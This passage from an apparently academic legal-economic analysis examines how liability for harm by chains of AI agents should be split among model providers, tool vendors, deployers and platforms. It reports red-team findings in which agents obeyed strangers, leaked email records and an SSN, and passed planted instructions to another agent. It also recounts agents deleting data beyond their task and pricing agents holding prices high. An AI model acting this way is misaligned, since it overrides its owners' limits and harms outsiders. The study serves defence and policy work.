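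When the two safeguards are complements, there is no cheapest cost avoider. The deployer's safeguard costs less, but a deployer that bore the whole loss would not adopt it alone, because it would spend $10,000 to save $5,000. A provider that bore the whole loss would not act alone either, because it would spend $20,000 to save $10,000. Both safeguards together cost $30,000 and save $80,000, so whichever firm bore the loss would gain by securing both, but only if it could pay or require the other to act.

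Splitting the loss equally works better here than it did in the running example. If the provider expects the deployer to have a reviewer on duty, adding its own safeguard saves the provider $37,500. If the deployer expects the model to ask, having a reviewer saves the deployer $35,000. But if each expects the other to do nothing, neither will add a safeguard.

Negligence also has difficulty with complements. Courts normally hold a careless party liable only if the harm would not have happened *but for* its carelessness. If neither firm added its safeguard, the provider can say that nobody would have answered even if the model had asked a question, and the deployer can say that the model would never have asked. Both would usually be right. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that the but-for requirement can leave a group of injurers stuck taking too little care, and compares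 these situations with precedents in which courts did not insist on the requirement. Courts should probably not insist on it in AI agent cases either when each firm's only defence is the other's omission.

When one firm's safeguard can largely replace another's, each firm may wait for the other to act. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that firms which don't know each other's costs cannot predict which of them a court will hold liable. Suppose the provider and the deployer each think they have an even chance of bearing the whole loss, and a safeguard saves either firm $40,000 if the other does nothing but only $2,500 if the other acts. Each would then prefer the other to act, and both may wait. A fine for breaking a safety rule avoids this problem because a firm owes it whether or not an accident happens. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also suggest letting a firm that took care recover its costs.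 Their case for fines assumes an ideal regulator. The waiting problem is most serious when the parties cannot talk beforehand, so it applies more to agents that meet by chance than to firms with a contract.

### What each layer can do

| Party | Precautions it controls | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training the model to refuse harmful requests and to ask before irreversible steps | Know which data a business can afford to lose, or who may give its agent orders |
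| Tool vendor | Narrow permissions, confirmation steps, an undo period | Tell whether the deployer wanted the command |
| Deployer | Limits on tasks and spending, human approval, backups | Retrain the model or redesign the tool |
| Platform where agents meet | Verified identities, limits on how often agents act, expulsion | Control what agents do elsewhere |

Permissions can block a bad command that training only makes less likely. An access token without permission to delete data prevents a deletion whether the model made a mistake, misread its instructions or followed an attacker's. The agent builder can similarly block a class of commands in ordinary code instead of relying on the model to follow written rules.

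Fixed limits also block useful work. A cloud host's customers delete storage on purpose every day, so its system cannot refuse every deletion. Delaying deletions would inconvenience only customers who need them to take effect at once. Human checks also limit useful work. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that a deployer could in theory avoid damage by verifying every output by hand, but this would make the agent much less useful.

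The old legal doctrine of *last clear chance* puts the loss on whoever had the final opportunity to prevent it. In a chain of agents, this would often be the tool vendor, whose system carries out the command. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that the doctrine generally fails to produce the right level of care. It would also give everyone earlier in the chain a reason to rely on the vendor to prevent harm, although the vendor knows least about what the deployer wanted.

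Any one of the safeguards would have saved the data in the PocketOS incident. Narrowing a token's permissions takes almost no effort, but every customer has to remember to do it. Railway could add an undo period once for all customers, so it was arguably the cheapest cost avoider.

### Failures among deployed agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in realistic conditions. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, files and other software. Four agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on two chat servers, and each had its own virtual machine. They could use email and run commands, with no restrictions on their tools. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

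The study describes eleven cases of failure and five attempts that the agents resisted. Different parties could have prevented different failures. The safeguards in this table are inferences from what went wrong, since the researchers did not test them.

| Failure | Likely safeguard | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, and one disclosed 124 email records | A list of people allowed to give orders, enforced by software | Deployer and agent builder |
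| An agent that could not delete a single email wiped its whole mail setup, although the message survived on the mail provider's server | A tool for deleting one message; the owner's approval for anything larger | Tool vendor and deployer |
| An agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, then disclosed it in another context | Better training; software that removes sensitive data | Model provider and tool vendor |
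| An outsider overloaded an owner's mail server | Limits on storage and incoming messages | Tool vendor or platform |
| An agent passed an outsider's planted instructions to a second agent | Partial protection from limits on what either agent may do | Every party, in part |

Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could fix from those that may require a different design. The planted instructions belong mainly in the second group. A language model receives both its owner's orders and a stranger's text as tokens, or pieces of text, so it cannot reliably tell them apart. Shapira and colleagues expect this weakness to remain even if developers add a layer that verifies identities. A model provider cannot remove the risk at a reasonable cost today, so the deployer and the tool vendor also need to limit the damage a misled agent can do.

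Shapira and colleagues asked who was at fault when the agent wiped its mail setup. They listed the stranger who made the request, the agent, the owner, the developers of OpenClaw and the model provider, but did not choose among them. All of these except the agent could have done something to prevent the harm.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but gives no failure rates. The software was early-stage and the researchers deliberately left the agents' tools unrestricted, so the results are weak evidence about agents in a well-run company. The five resisted attempts also show that training does some good. In one, an agent refused several times to forge the sender of an email.

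### Studies that count failures by cause

Cemri and colleagues (2025) produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the most widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems. It has 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of failures from an early version, based on more than 200 recorded runs of seven systems.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
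|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Unclear roles, or no rule for when to stop |
| Coordination between agents | 37% | One agent withholds or ignores information |
| Checking the result | 21% | The system stops too early or accepts a wrong answer |

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the human annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes how the collection later grew to 1,642 runs, which a language model labelled. *Maat* (2026) notes that the latest revision's percentages differ from those in earlier drafts, so the table is only a rough guide.

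These figures suggest that much of the trouble comes from how people design the system around the model. *ToMAS* (2026) draws the same conclusion, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as saying that better base models "will be insufficient" to fix all the failure types. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that simple prompt changes were not enough either, and that the systems needed deeper structural changes. *ToMAS* also cites a study in which closed-loop designs, which feed results back to earlier steps for correction, neutralised more than 40% of the faults that caused one-way pipelines to collapse. Coordination failures persisted despite such changes.

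This is good evidence for holding agent builders and deployers responsible for part of the harm, but it doesn't identify the cheapest cost avoider. The groups describe how a run went wrong, not what prevention would have cost or who should have paid. If an agent receives an ambiguous task, the deployer could write a clearer one or the provider could train the model to ask what it means. To compare these safeguards, researchers would have to add each one separately to the same system and measure the drop in harm and the cost. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets one failure carry several labels because its causes can interact, so a single percentage for each party is also doubtful. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so the model's share of failures may have changed.

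In most of these runs, the task also failed without harming anyone outside the system. Incidents in real businesses may have a different mix of causes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 such incidents, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. A deployer could contain many of these with a spending cap.

MAST covers agents that share one coordinator and workspace, so it describes a chain inside one firm better than one that spans several. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that serve different owners and cannot see each other's records. Some of these failures are not in MAST. For example, an agent may not discover that another agent could do the job, or may choose a helper because of how its description is worded. A platform that keeps a directory of agents could reduce both problems, but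 a model provider would have little influence over the directory's contents.

### Liability that follows control

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains mostly responsible. At level 5, it decides what to do and how to do it with little human involvement, and the developer is mainly responsible. The brief's summary says this shift begins at level 3, but its main text treats the user as in charge through level 3 and shifts liability away from the user at levels 4 and 5. The brief defines "developer" as everyone who builds the model or the software around it, and Interface would often hold them jointly responsible so that victims don't have to work out who did what.

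British law on self-driving vehicles offers a model. When a car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is not responsible for how it drives, and an insurer compensates the victim before seeking repayment from whoever was responsible. Interface thinks similar levels of human control for agents would encourage developers to build in approval steps, because developers would be less liable for agents under more human control.

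The proposal's main problem is that a deployer that doesn't control an agent's steps may still control its limits. PocketOS did not supervise each command, but it decided where to keep a powerful token. If a court placed the agent in the running example at level 5 and freed the deployer from liability, the deployer would skip its $10,000 precaution. The total cost would then be at least $62,000 instead of $52,000, unless the other firms could persuade the deployer to take the precaution. Interface recognises this danger and says that users should keep a duty to choose and oversee agents carefully. Given this essential caveat, the levels can guide what care a court should expect, but they don't determine who pays.

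Courts would also struggle to assign an agent an autonomy level. On a different scale, from 0 to 5, Shapira and colleagues placed their agents at level 2 for understanding but found them taking actions suited to level 4. Deployers can often change an agent's autonomy in its settings, so tying liability to these levels would also reward firms for supervising less, as the control test for independent contractors does. Kolt cites a related suggestion by Cobbe and colleagues that companies may deliberately spread responsibility among many parties.

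*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, from the computing hardware to the records of the system's conduct. Liability for a failure in a layer could then fall on whoever controls it. This would work well if one layer plainly malfunctioned. In the PocketOS incident, though, Railway's interface carried out a valid command sent with a valid token, so whether Railway's layer failed depends on what a court thinks a careful host should have built.

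### People who chose the agent and outsiders

Herbosch distinguishes people who chose to rely on an agent from outsiders it harms. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool can decide how far to trust it, and bearing the loss gives that client a reason to be careful. The developer's main task is then to describe the tool accurately, so that buyers can choose a better one. But developers cannot fully describe a system whose behavior they cannot predict. For highly complex products such as driverless cars, Herbosch therefore prefers strict liability, reduced if the user was careless.

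A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car has no such choice, and making the cyclist bear the loss would not make the car safer. Herbosch would give outsiders a claim against both the developer and the deployer. The developer would be strictly liable, while the deployer's duty would again depend on how well it could understand the risk. The standard of care should also rise as the technology improves. A doctor who uses an outdated agent may be careless even if it outperforms human doctors, provided a better one was reasonably available.

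This distinction is more useful than a level of autonomy because it depends on what each person could have done to prevent the harm. It works well for the Australian who lost a place in a fitness class to a stranger's agent. PocketOS's customers are harder to classify because they chose the booking software but not the agent. On Herbosch's reasoning, they should count as outsiders with respect to the agent, although a rental business could easily have kept its own copy of the next day's bookings.

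### Harm that arises only from interaction

*The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that accidents can result from interactions among controllers even if every component works as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. In a mild example from *Agents of Chaos*, two agents instructed to reply to each other's messages kept talking for at least nine days. A time limit on either agent would have ended the conversation, and a deployer has its own reason to set one because it pays for the computing.

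Second opinions can fail in a similar way. Two of the agents correctly rejected an impostor's message, but both relied on the same chat account that the impostor claimed had been stolen. Their agreement increased confidence without providing an independent check. But interaction helped in one case, when an agent warned another about a suspicious request and they agreed on a more cautious policy.

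Pricing agents are harder to deal with because the firms that could prevent the harm profit from it. Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, and competition would normally keep its price near $70. Each shop tells its agent to maximise profit. Each agent checks the other's price every minute and matches any cut, so cutting the price wins almost no customers. Both agents learn not to do it, and the price settles at $90 without the agents communicating. If the shops together sell 10,000 kettles a year, their customers overpay by $200,000 a year. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that fairly simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices high without communicating.

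Neither shop has been careless in the ordinary sense, and American price-fixing law generally requires an agreement, so the customers may have no claim. The model provider cannot see the market and would have trouble training a model to recognise the problem, since matching a competitor's price is usually legitimate. Either shop could tell its agent to ignore the other's prices, but it would give up profit to benefit its customers.

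If both shops sell through one marketplace, the marketplace is probably the cheapest cost avoider. It sees every price and could limit each seller to one change a day. A shop that cut its price would then win a day's customers before the other could respond. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale also earns more when prices are high, so it would need a legal reason to act. A vendor that supplied the pricing software to both shops could impose the same limit and might have the same conflict of interest.

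If the shops share neither a marketplace nor a vendor, only they can prevent the harm. Making each shop repay its own $100,000 overcharge would remove the profit from high prices, but a court would first have to estimate what the kettle would have cost if the agents had competed.

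## Whether the harm can be traced to one party

A firm that could prevent a harm has little reason to do so if nobody can prove afterwards that it was careless. Suppose liability in the running example requires fault, and the model provider is the only careless firm. It expects to pay $50,000 if courts always discover its carelessness. If victims can prove it only 30% of the time, the provider expects to pay $15,000, so it saves money by skipping its $20,000 precaution. Taking the precaution saves money only if the provider expects victims to prove its fault more than 40% of the time. The threshold is 33% for the deployer and 30% for a tool vendor that can pay the damages.

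Courts can also blame a careful firm by mistake, which further weakens the incentive to be careful. Even with all three precautions in place, there is a 1% chance of harm. If courts wrongly blamed the provider for half those accidents, being careful would cost it $25,000 instead of $20,000. Victims would then have to prove real carelessness more than half the time for the precaution to save the provider money.

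### How well software can find the cause

A chain of agents can leave a log too long for people to read in full, so researchers are trying to get language models to find the cause of a failure. In this task, called *failure attribution*, the model receives the record of a failed run and must name the agent at fault and the step where that agent went wrong.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a failure to the responsible agent and step. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, which three experts spent about 84 hours labelling. A step counts as decisive if replacing it with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the failure is attributed to the earliest. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in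 identifying the step.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested some on the harder part of Who&When, which comes from a hand-designed system. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 named the right step in 39%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 cases. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, compared sixteen systems on benchmarks including the newer TraceElephant and Who&When Pro.

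| Benchmark | Failures it contains | Best result for the agent | Best result for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 methods | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, hand-designed system, 2026 | 58 (28 tested) | 82% | 39% |
| TraceElephant, 2026 | 220 | 71% | 38% |
| Who&When Pro, 2026 | 12,326 | 69% | 72% |

The two figures in the same row often come from different systems. The high score for steps on Who&When Pro is due in large part to how it was built. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one known error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so every failure has exactly one inserted cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that real failures often come from several errors that compound. The position of the labelled step can also distort results, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection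 and Attribution* (2026), because a method can score well by learning where mistakes usually occur.

Accuracy can probably improve even without larger models. Zheng and colleagues found that small models contain more information about the cause than they give in their answers. On the hand-designed system, one such model identified the right step 7% of the time with the best of three prompting methods. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations identified it 29% of the time.

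Long logs make the task harder. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failures with a median log of 286,000 tokens, over a hundred times the median for the automatically generated part of Who&When. They assign the fault to a component, such as the model, the software around it or the test environment, which is close to what a court would want to know. Claude Opus 4.8 first scored 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false causes. It scored 0.608 after three further prompts to challenge its answer and read evidence it had not yet examined. Raj and colleagues say that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in also had to go through the record repeatedly, and found something new each time.

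*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that simpler attribution methods often blame the last agent, where the error became visible, instead of the earlier one that caused it. In a chain that ends with a tool, this bias would often make the tool vendor pay for harm caused by firms earlier in the chain.

Human experts would not settle the matter either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16%, and just one marked 56%. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one. In a lawsuit, each side could find an expert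 who honestly supports its version.

Some of this disagreement is about whom to blame, and more data would not resolve it. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Who&When would usually blame the first agent because its mistake came earlier. TraceElephant blames the checker because the run could still have succeeded until the checker failed. TraceElephant's convention closely resembles the doctrine of last clear chance, and adopting it can shift a loss from one firm to another on the same evidence.

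Identifying the responsible agent also may not identify the responsible firm. All the agents in the automatically generated part of Who&When ran on the same OpenAI model, so naming the right agent leaves open whether the model, the agent's instructions or its tools were to blame. Accuracy of 70% or 80% in identifying agents therefore does not establish that victims could prove a model provider's fault more than 40% of the time.

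### What logs record and where they stop

TraceElephant, a benchmark built by Chen, Wang and colleagues, gives a good idea of what a complete record contains. For each step, it stores which agent acted, everything that agent received, what it produced, and the inputs and results of any tool it called. It also stores the agents' instructions and the system's design. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured how much these details help.

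| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, with the option to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

They also reviewed the original Who&When cases, which contain only outputs, and judged that nobody could reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them.

A firm that runs its own chain can keep a full record, but when several firms are involved, each usually has only part of the record. In the PocketOS incident, Cursor's records could show the agent's instructions and commands, and Railway's could show that it had received a deletion request with a valid token. Only PocketOS would know why it had created the token. An investigator would need all of these records and a way to match their entries. Engineers match entries within large software systems by giving each task an identification number, which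 every program working on the task copies into its log.

In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan writes that the open-source project OpenTelemetry has published conventions for recording agents' actions. But agents typically leave no record of what they pass to each other, and a deployer may not know which outside agents its own agent has called. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff, listing the agent's name, its developer, the instructions it received and the output it produced.

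A log entry naming an agent is useful to a victim only if the name can be traced to someone who can pay. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, so both identifiers and registries need to point to a verified owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) treats traceability as a key requirement for letting groups of agents take consequential actions.

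Even a perfect log would not prove that a model provider was negligent, because the evidence of how the provider trained and tested the model is in its own files.

Gabison and Xian describe a legal claim that may need less tracing. They think a principal's duty to supervise its agents is likely to cover an AI agent's choice of other agents. A victim could then argue that the deployer should have restricted which outside agents its own agent could call. The deployer's settings would be the main evidence, and nobody would have to work out which outside agent made the decisive mistake.

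An ordinary negligence rule gives a careless firm a reason to keep poor logs. Suppose good logs would raise the chance of proving the model provider's fault from 30% to 60%. With poor logs, the provider skips a $20,000 precaution and expects to pay $15,000 in damages. With good logs, it would expect to pay $30,000 in damages if it did the same, so it would take the precaution. Keeping poor logs saves the provider $5,000 but leaves the chance of harm at 5% instead of 1%, which raises the expected harm to victims by $40,000.

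### Faults that each caused the whole harm

When several faults were each necessary for a harm, as in the PocketOS deletion, each fault caused the whole harm, so nobody can work out each firm's share from the logs.

Researchers can run the courts' but-for test as an experiment. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries replacements for one step of a failed run, reruns the later steps each time, and counts the original step as a cause of the failure if any replacement leads to success. When the steps cannot be rerun, it has to predict the result. This would be the case for most harm that crosses company boundaries, since cloud hosts will not let an investigator repeat a deletion on live data.

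The but-for test gives odd results when two faults are each sufficient. Suppose a model wrongly decides to delete a customer's records and sends the command by two routes at once. One route is open because the deployer left a full-access token in a file, and the other because the tool vendor left an administrative page unprotected. Either route is enough to erase the records. Here is how three methods would treat the three faults:

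- **The but-for test.** Without the model's error, the records survive, so the error is a cause. Without the token, the command still succeeds through the vendor's page, so the deployer's fault is not a cause. The vendor's fault is not a cause either, for the same reason.
- **Degree of responsibility.** The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed this measure in "Responsibility and Blame" (2004). Count the fewest other things, *k*, that would have to change before the fault became decisive. The degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). The model's error is already decisive, so its degree is 1. The token would become decisive if the vendor's page had been secure, which is one change, so its degree is 1/2. The same goes for the vendor's page.
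- **The Shapley value.** The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Add the three faults one at a time, in every possible order, and note which one completes the harm. In the order token, model error, page, for example, the model error completes it. The model error does so in four of the six orders, and the other two faults in one each.

| Fault | But-for cause | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Share of $1,000,000 by degree, scaled | Share by Shapley value |
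|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error | Yes | 1 | 2/3 | $500,000 | $666,667 |
| Deployer's token | No | 1/2 | 1/6 | $250,000 | $166,667 |
| Vendor's page | No | 1/2 | 1/6 | $250,000 | $166,667 |

The degrees of responsibility add up to 2, so a court would have to scale them down before using them to divide an award. Under the but-for test, the provider would pay the whole award. The deployer and the vendor would then have no reason to close their routes, as long as each expected the other's route to stay open.

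Legal scholars have a broader test, which counts a fault as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. The token and the model's error form such a set, and so do the page and the error, so all three faults are causes. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) draws on this test in its theory of accountability for groups of people and AI agents, and treats joint and several liability as a precedent for distributing accountability among parties.

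The Shapley value always divides exactly the whole loss, which makes it the most convenient of these measures for a court. But each firm's share depends on how someone counts the faults. If the model provider and the deployer each made one necessary mistake, each bears half. If the victim's lawyer splits the provider's mistake into poor training and a missing test, both necessary, the provider's share rises to two-thirds. None of these measures accounts for how careless each firm was or how little its precaution would have cost, both of which a jury can consider.

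### How mock jurors divide the blame

The 199 mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which appeared in November 2026, were Americans with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers taught them to look for a lack of care that led to a foreseeable harm. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

- A fan uses AI and other software to imitate an influencer's voice and posts the recordings online. A scammer plays one of them to her husband to convince him that she has been kidnapped.
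- A man asks an AI system for a diet plan on behalf of a friend and adds his own advice to fast. The friend, who has not told him about a kidney condition, ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces passages of it for other users.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix a slow website. To free up space, the agent deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

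The experiment had three phases:

1. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the user and the AI system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and divided the fault a third time with a calculator that displayed the amounts.

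In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system. They blamed it much more often in the novel and server cases, where it had contributed to the harm, than in the other two cases.

Nguyen and colleagues used two measures to determine where that blame went in the second phase. One participant first gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%, and ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. The first measure compares the final shares with what they would be if the deployer inherited the AI system's whole share, in this case 10%, 55% and 35%. By this measure, some of the AI system's blame moved to the victim or the user in 73% of the responses that had blamed it. The stricter measure allows all three shares to grow in proportion, in this case to about 12%, 47% and 41%, and counts only shifts beyond that. By this measure,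 the figure was 27%.

Learning the sharing rule rarely changed the findings. Some participants learned rules with a threshold, such as one that makes a defendant liable for everything once its share reaches 51%. Only 10 of their 258 responses crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned rules without one. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, though together they shifted results slightly in victims' favour. Most participants who crossed a threshold and explained why gave a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%.

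Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users who unintentionally contribute to an indivisible harm. The victim could then collect from a careless deployer any share that jurors had shifted to a user with no money. This would not help when jurors shifted the blame only to the victim, which happened in 24% of the responses that had blamed the AI system. They also infer from the third phase that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay.

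This inference is plausible but rests on small groups. For the 51% rule, the results do not rule out a shift of up to 15 percentage points in victims' favour. The participants also read only one paragraph about each case, heard no lawyers and did not deliberate with each other.

For chains of agents, the experiment's main limitation is that it treated the model's developer and the deployer as one company, so it doesn't show how jurors would divide the blame between, say, Anthropic and Cursor. Nguyen and colleagues reason that such companies can agree between themselves who bears the loss. But a private agreement does little for a victim if one company cannot pay, and unrelated firms will have no contract with each other.

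### What the law can do when tracing fails

#### Making careless defendants prove their innocence

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and bird shot hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could show that he had not caused it. In a later opinion quoted by the legal research service Alexi, the court explained that otherwise both careless men might escape liability and the victim would get nothing. FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary* describes the case as the first to shift the burden of proof in this way.

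The rule would work well if two firms' agents had both flooded a company's server with requests and only one had caused it to fail. Each firm would want to keep good logs, because the logs might clear it. But the victim would first have to prove that both firms were careless. The rule becomes harsh as the number of firms grows. If 40 organisations' agents followed the same hidden instructions and only one organisation's agent did the damage, each organisation would have a 2.5% chance of being responsible and could still owe the full amount.

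#### Dividing the loss by market share

The same court faced a much larger group in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for a tumour she herself developed many years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to claim damages from each defendant in proportion to its share of the market, unless the defendant could prove it had not made the pills. In 1988 the court added that each company owed only its own share.

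Over many cases, dividing liability by market share makes each company pay for roughly the harm it caused, as long as all the products are equally dangerous. DES pills had the same formula, but AI models differ. Suppose one model has 80% of the market and causes one accident per million tasks, while another has 20% and causes six per million. The second model causes 60% of the accidents, but its provider would pay for only 20% of them and would have little reason to make it safer.

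Recorded activity would often be a better measure. If a platform logged 10,000 harmful requests and one firm's agents sent 500 of them, that firm could owe 5% of the loss. A firm could then reduce its bill by limiting the harmful requests its agents send.

#### Holding a whole industry liable

In *Hall v. E. I. du Pont* (1972), children injured by blasting caps in separate accidents sued six companies that made up almost the whole American industry. In some of the accidents, nobody could identify the manufacturer. The children alleged that the companies had jointly decided on safety features and warnings through their trade association. A federal court in New York was willing to hold the companies jointly liable if the children could prove joint control of the risk. The court in *Sindell* refused to extend this idea to some 200 drug companies.

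The idea could apply to a few large AI companies that together wrote a standard for communication between agents and left out any way to identify an agent's owner. The victim would have to show that the missing feature contributed to the harm, but would not have to identify whose agent caused it. The idea would not apply to companies that merely sell similar products. A legislature could also charge every firm in a group for the full harm. This would not require tracing the harm to one firm, but it would collect far more than the loss.

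#### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with tracing mainly through rules of evidence. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets (Article 9). Article 10 then tells courts what to presume:

- A product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
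- A defect caused the harm if the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- A court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

For an agent sold as one product, these rules make tracing mostly unnecessary. The agent is defective whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it, so the victim can claim from the manufacturer. If the agents of two unrelated firms interact, the victim still has to show that a particular firm's product probably was defective and caused the harm.

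The directive's penalty for withholding logs doesn't apply to a firm that never kept any. The presumption for complex cases may still help the victim, but a legal duty to keep logs, with a presumption of fault against firms that breach it, would close the gap more reliably.

#### A presumption against the firm whose agent gave the orders

Srinivasan suggests several ways to divide liability when agents from different developers combine without a person's approval. One is to presume that the developer of the agent that directed the others is mainly responsible. That developer probably did not choose the other agents, but it can restrict which agents its product calls and make the product record every handoff.

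This rule rewards good logs most directly. Suppose a developer faces $40,000 a year in expected liability under the presumption, and handoff logs would let it show in half the cases that another firm was mainly responsible. The logs would then save it $20,000 a year. Under ordinary negligence, they might only help victims sue it.

It also suits some harm between strangers. In the Australian case, the man's agent allegedly started the sequence by hacking the gym's booking system, so the agent's developer would have to show that someone else was mainly responsible. The person who lost the place in the class would not need to trace how the agent hacked the system.

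When no agent directs the others, it is not obvious which party the presumption should apply to. If two or three firms were careless, shifting the burden of proof as in *Summers* seems the best substitute, because each firm can use its logs to clear itself. If there are dozens, it is fairer to divide the loss among them in proportion to their recorded activity.

All these rules assume that the victim can find at least some of the firms involved. If an agent's operator is anonymous, a court could instead hold the platform liable for letting the agent act without verifying who owned it. A platform that expected to pay in such cases would have good reason to check who owns an agent before letting it in.

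## Whether insolvency, contracts and insurance undo the rule

A victim who traces the harm and wins in court may still go unpaid if the defendant is insolvent. The firms in the chain may also have agreed by contract that somebody else will bear the cost, or have insured themselves against it. Insolvency, contracts and insurance can each leave the liable firm with little reason to take care.

### A firm weighs only what it can lose

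*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of parties that cannot pay. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability the same as one with a $30,000 liability, because he loses everything in both cases.

In Shavell's model, a party spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. A strictly liable party whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*. The party takes less care as *y* falls, and below some level of *y* it takes none. The tool vendor's assets in the running example are below that level, since its $12,000 precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $3,000.

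Insolvency also leads firms to sell products they should not sell at all. Suppose the vendor earns $15,000 from a tool that raises the chance of a $1,000,000 harm by four percentage points. The expected harm is $40,000, but the vendor expects to lose only $4,000, so it sells the tool.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because due care lets a firm escape liability completely instead of only making it less likely. Suppose the vendor had $350,000 and the other two firms were careful. The $12,000 precaution would save the vendor only $10,500 under strict liability for the whole loss, but $14,000 under negligence, which is enough to justify taking it. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses Shavell's ranking for care that costs money rather than effort. That matters for AI, where most precautions cost money, but it changes little in this example. Spending $12,000 on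 care leaves the vendor with $12,000 less to lose in an accident, which lowers the assets it needs for the precaution to be worthwhile under strict liability only from $400,000 to about $396,000. Under negligence it still needs only $300,000.

### Models and companies with nothing behind them

Suppose the model in the running example comes from volunteers who have no money and publish its weights for free. No liability rule gives them a financial reason to spend $20,000 on safety. But a company that builds on the model has the weights, so it may be able to do the retraining itself. If that company bears the whole loss and can pay it, spending the $20,000 saves it $40,000. So a penniless provider is a serious problem mainly when whoever runs the model is also penniless, or is anonymous.

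A rich firm can also deliberately run its agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Suppose a deployer with $5 million sets up a subsidiary with $50,000. The $10,000 precaution would save the subsidiary only $1,000, so the subsidiary skips it. If no one in the chain takes precautions, the expected harm is $100,000, and the subsidiary expects to pay $5,000 of it.

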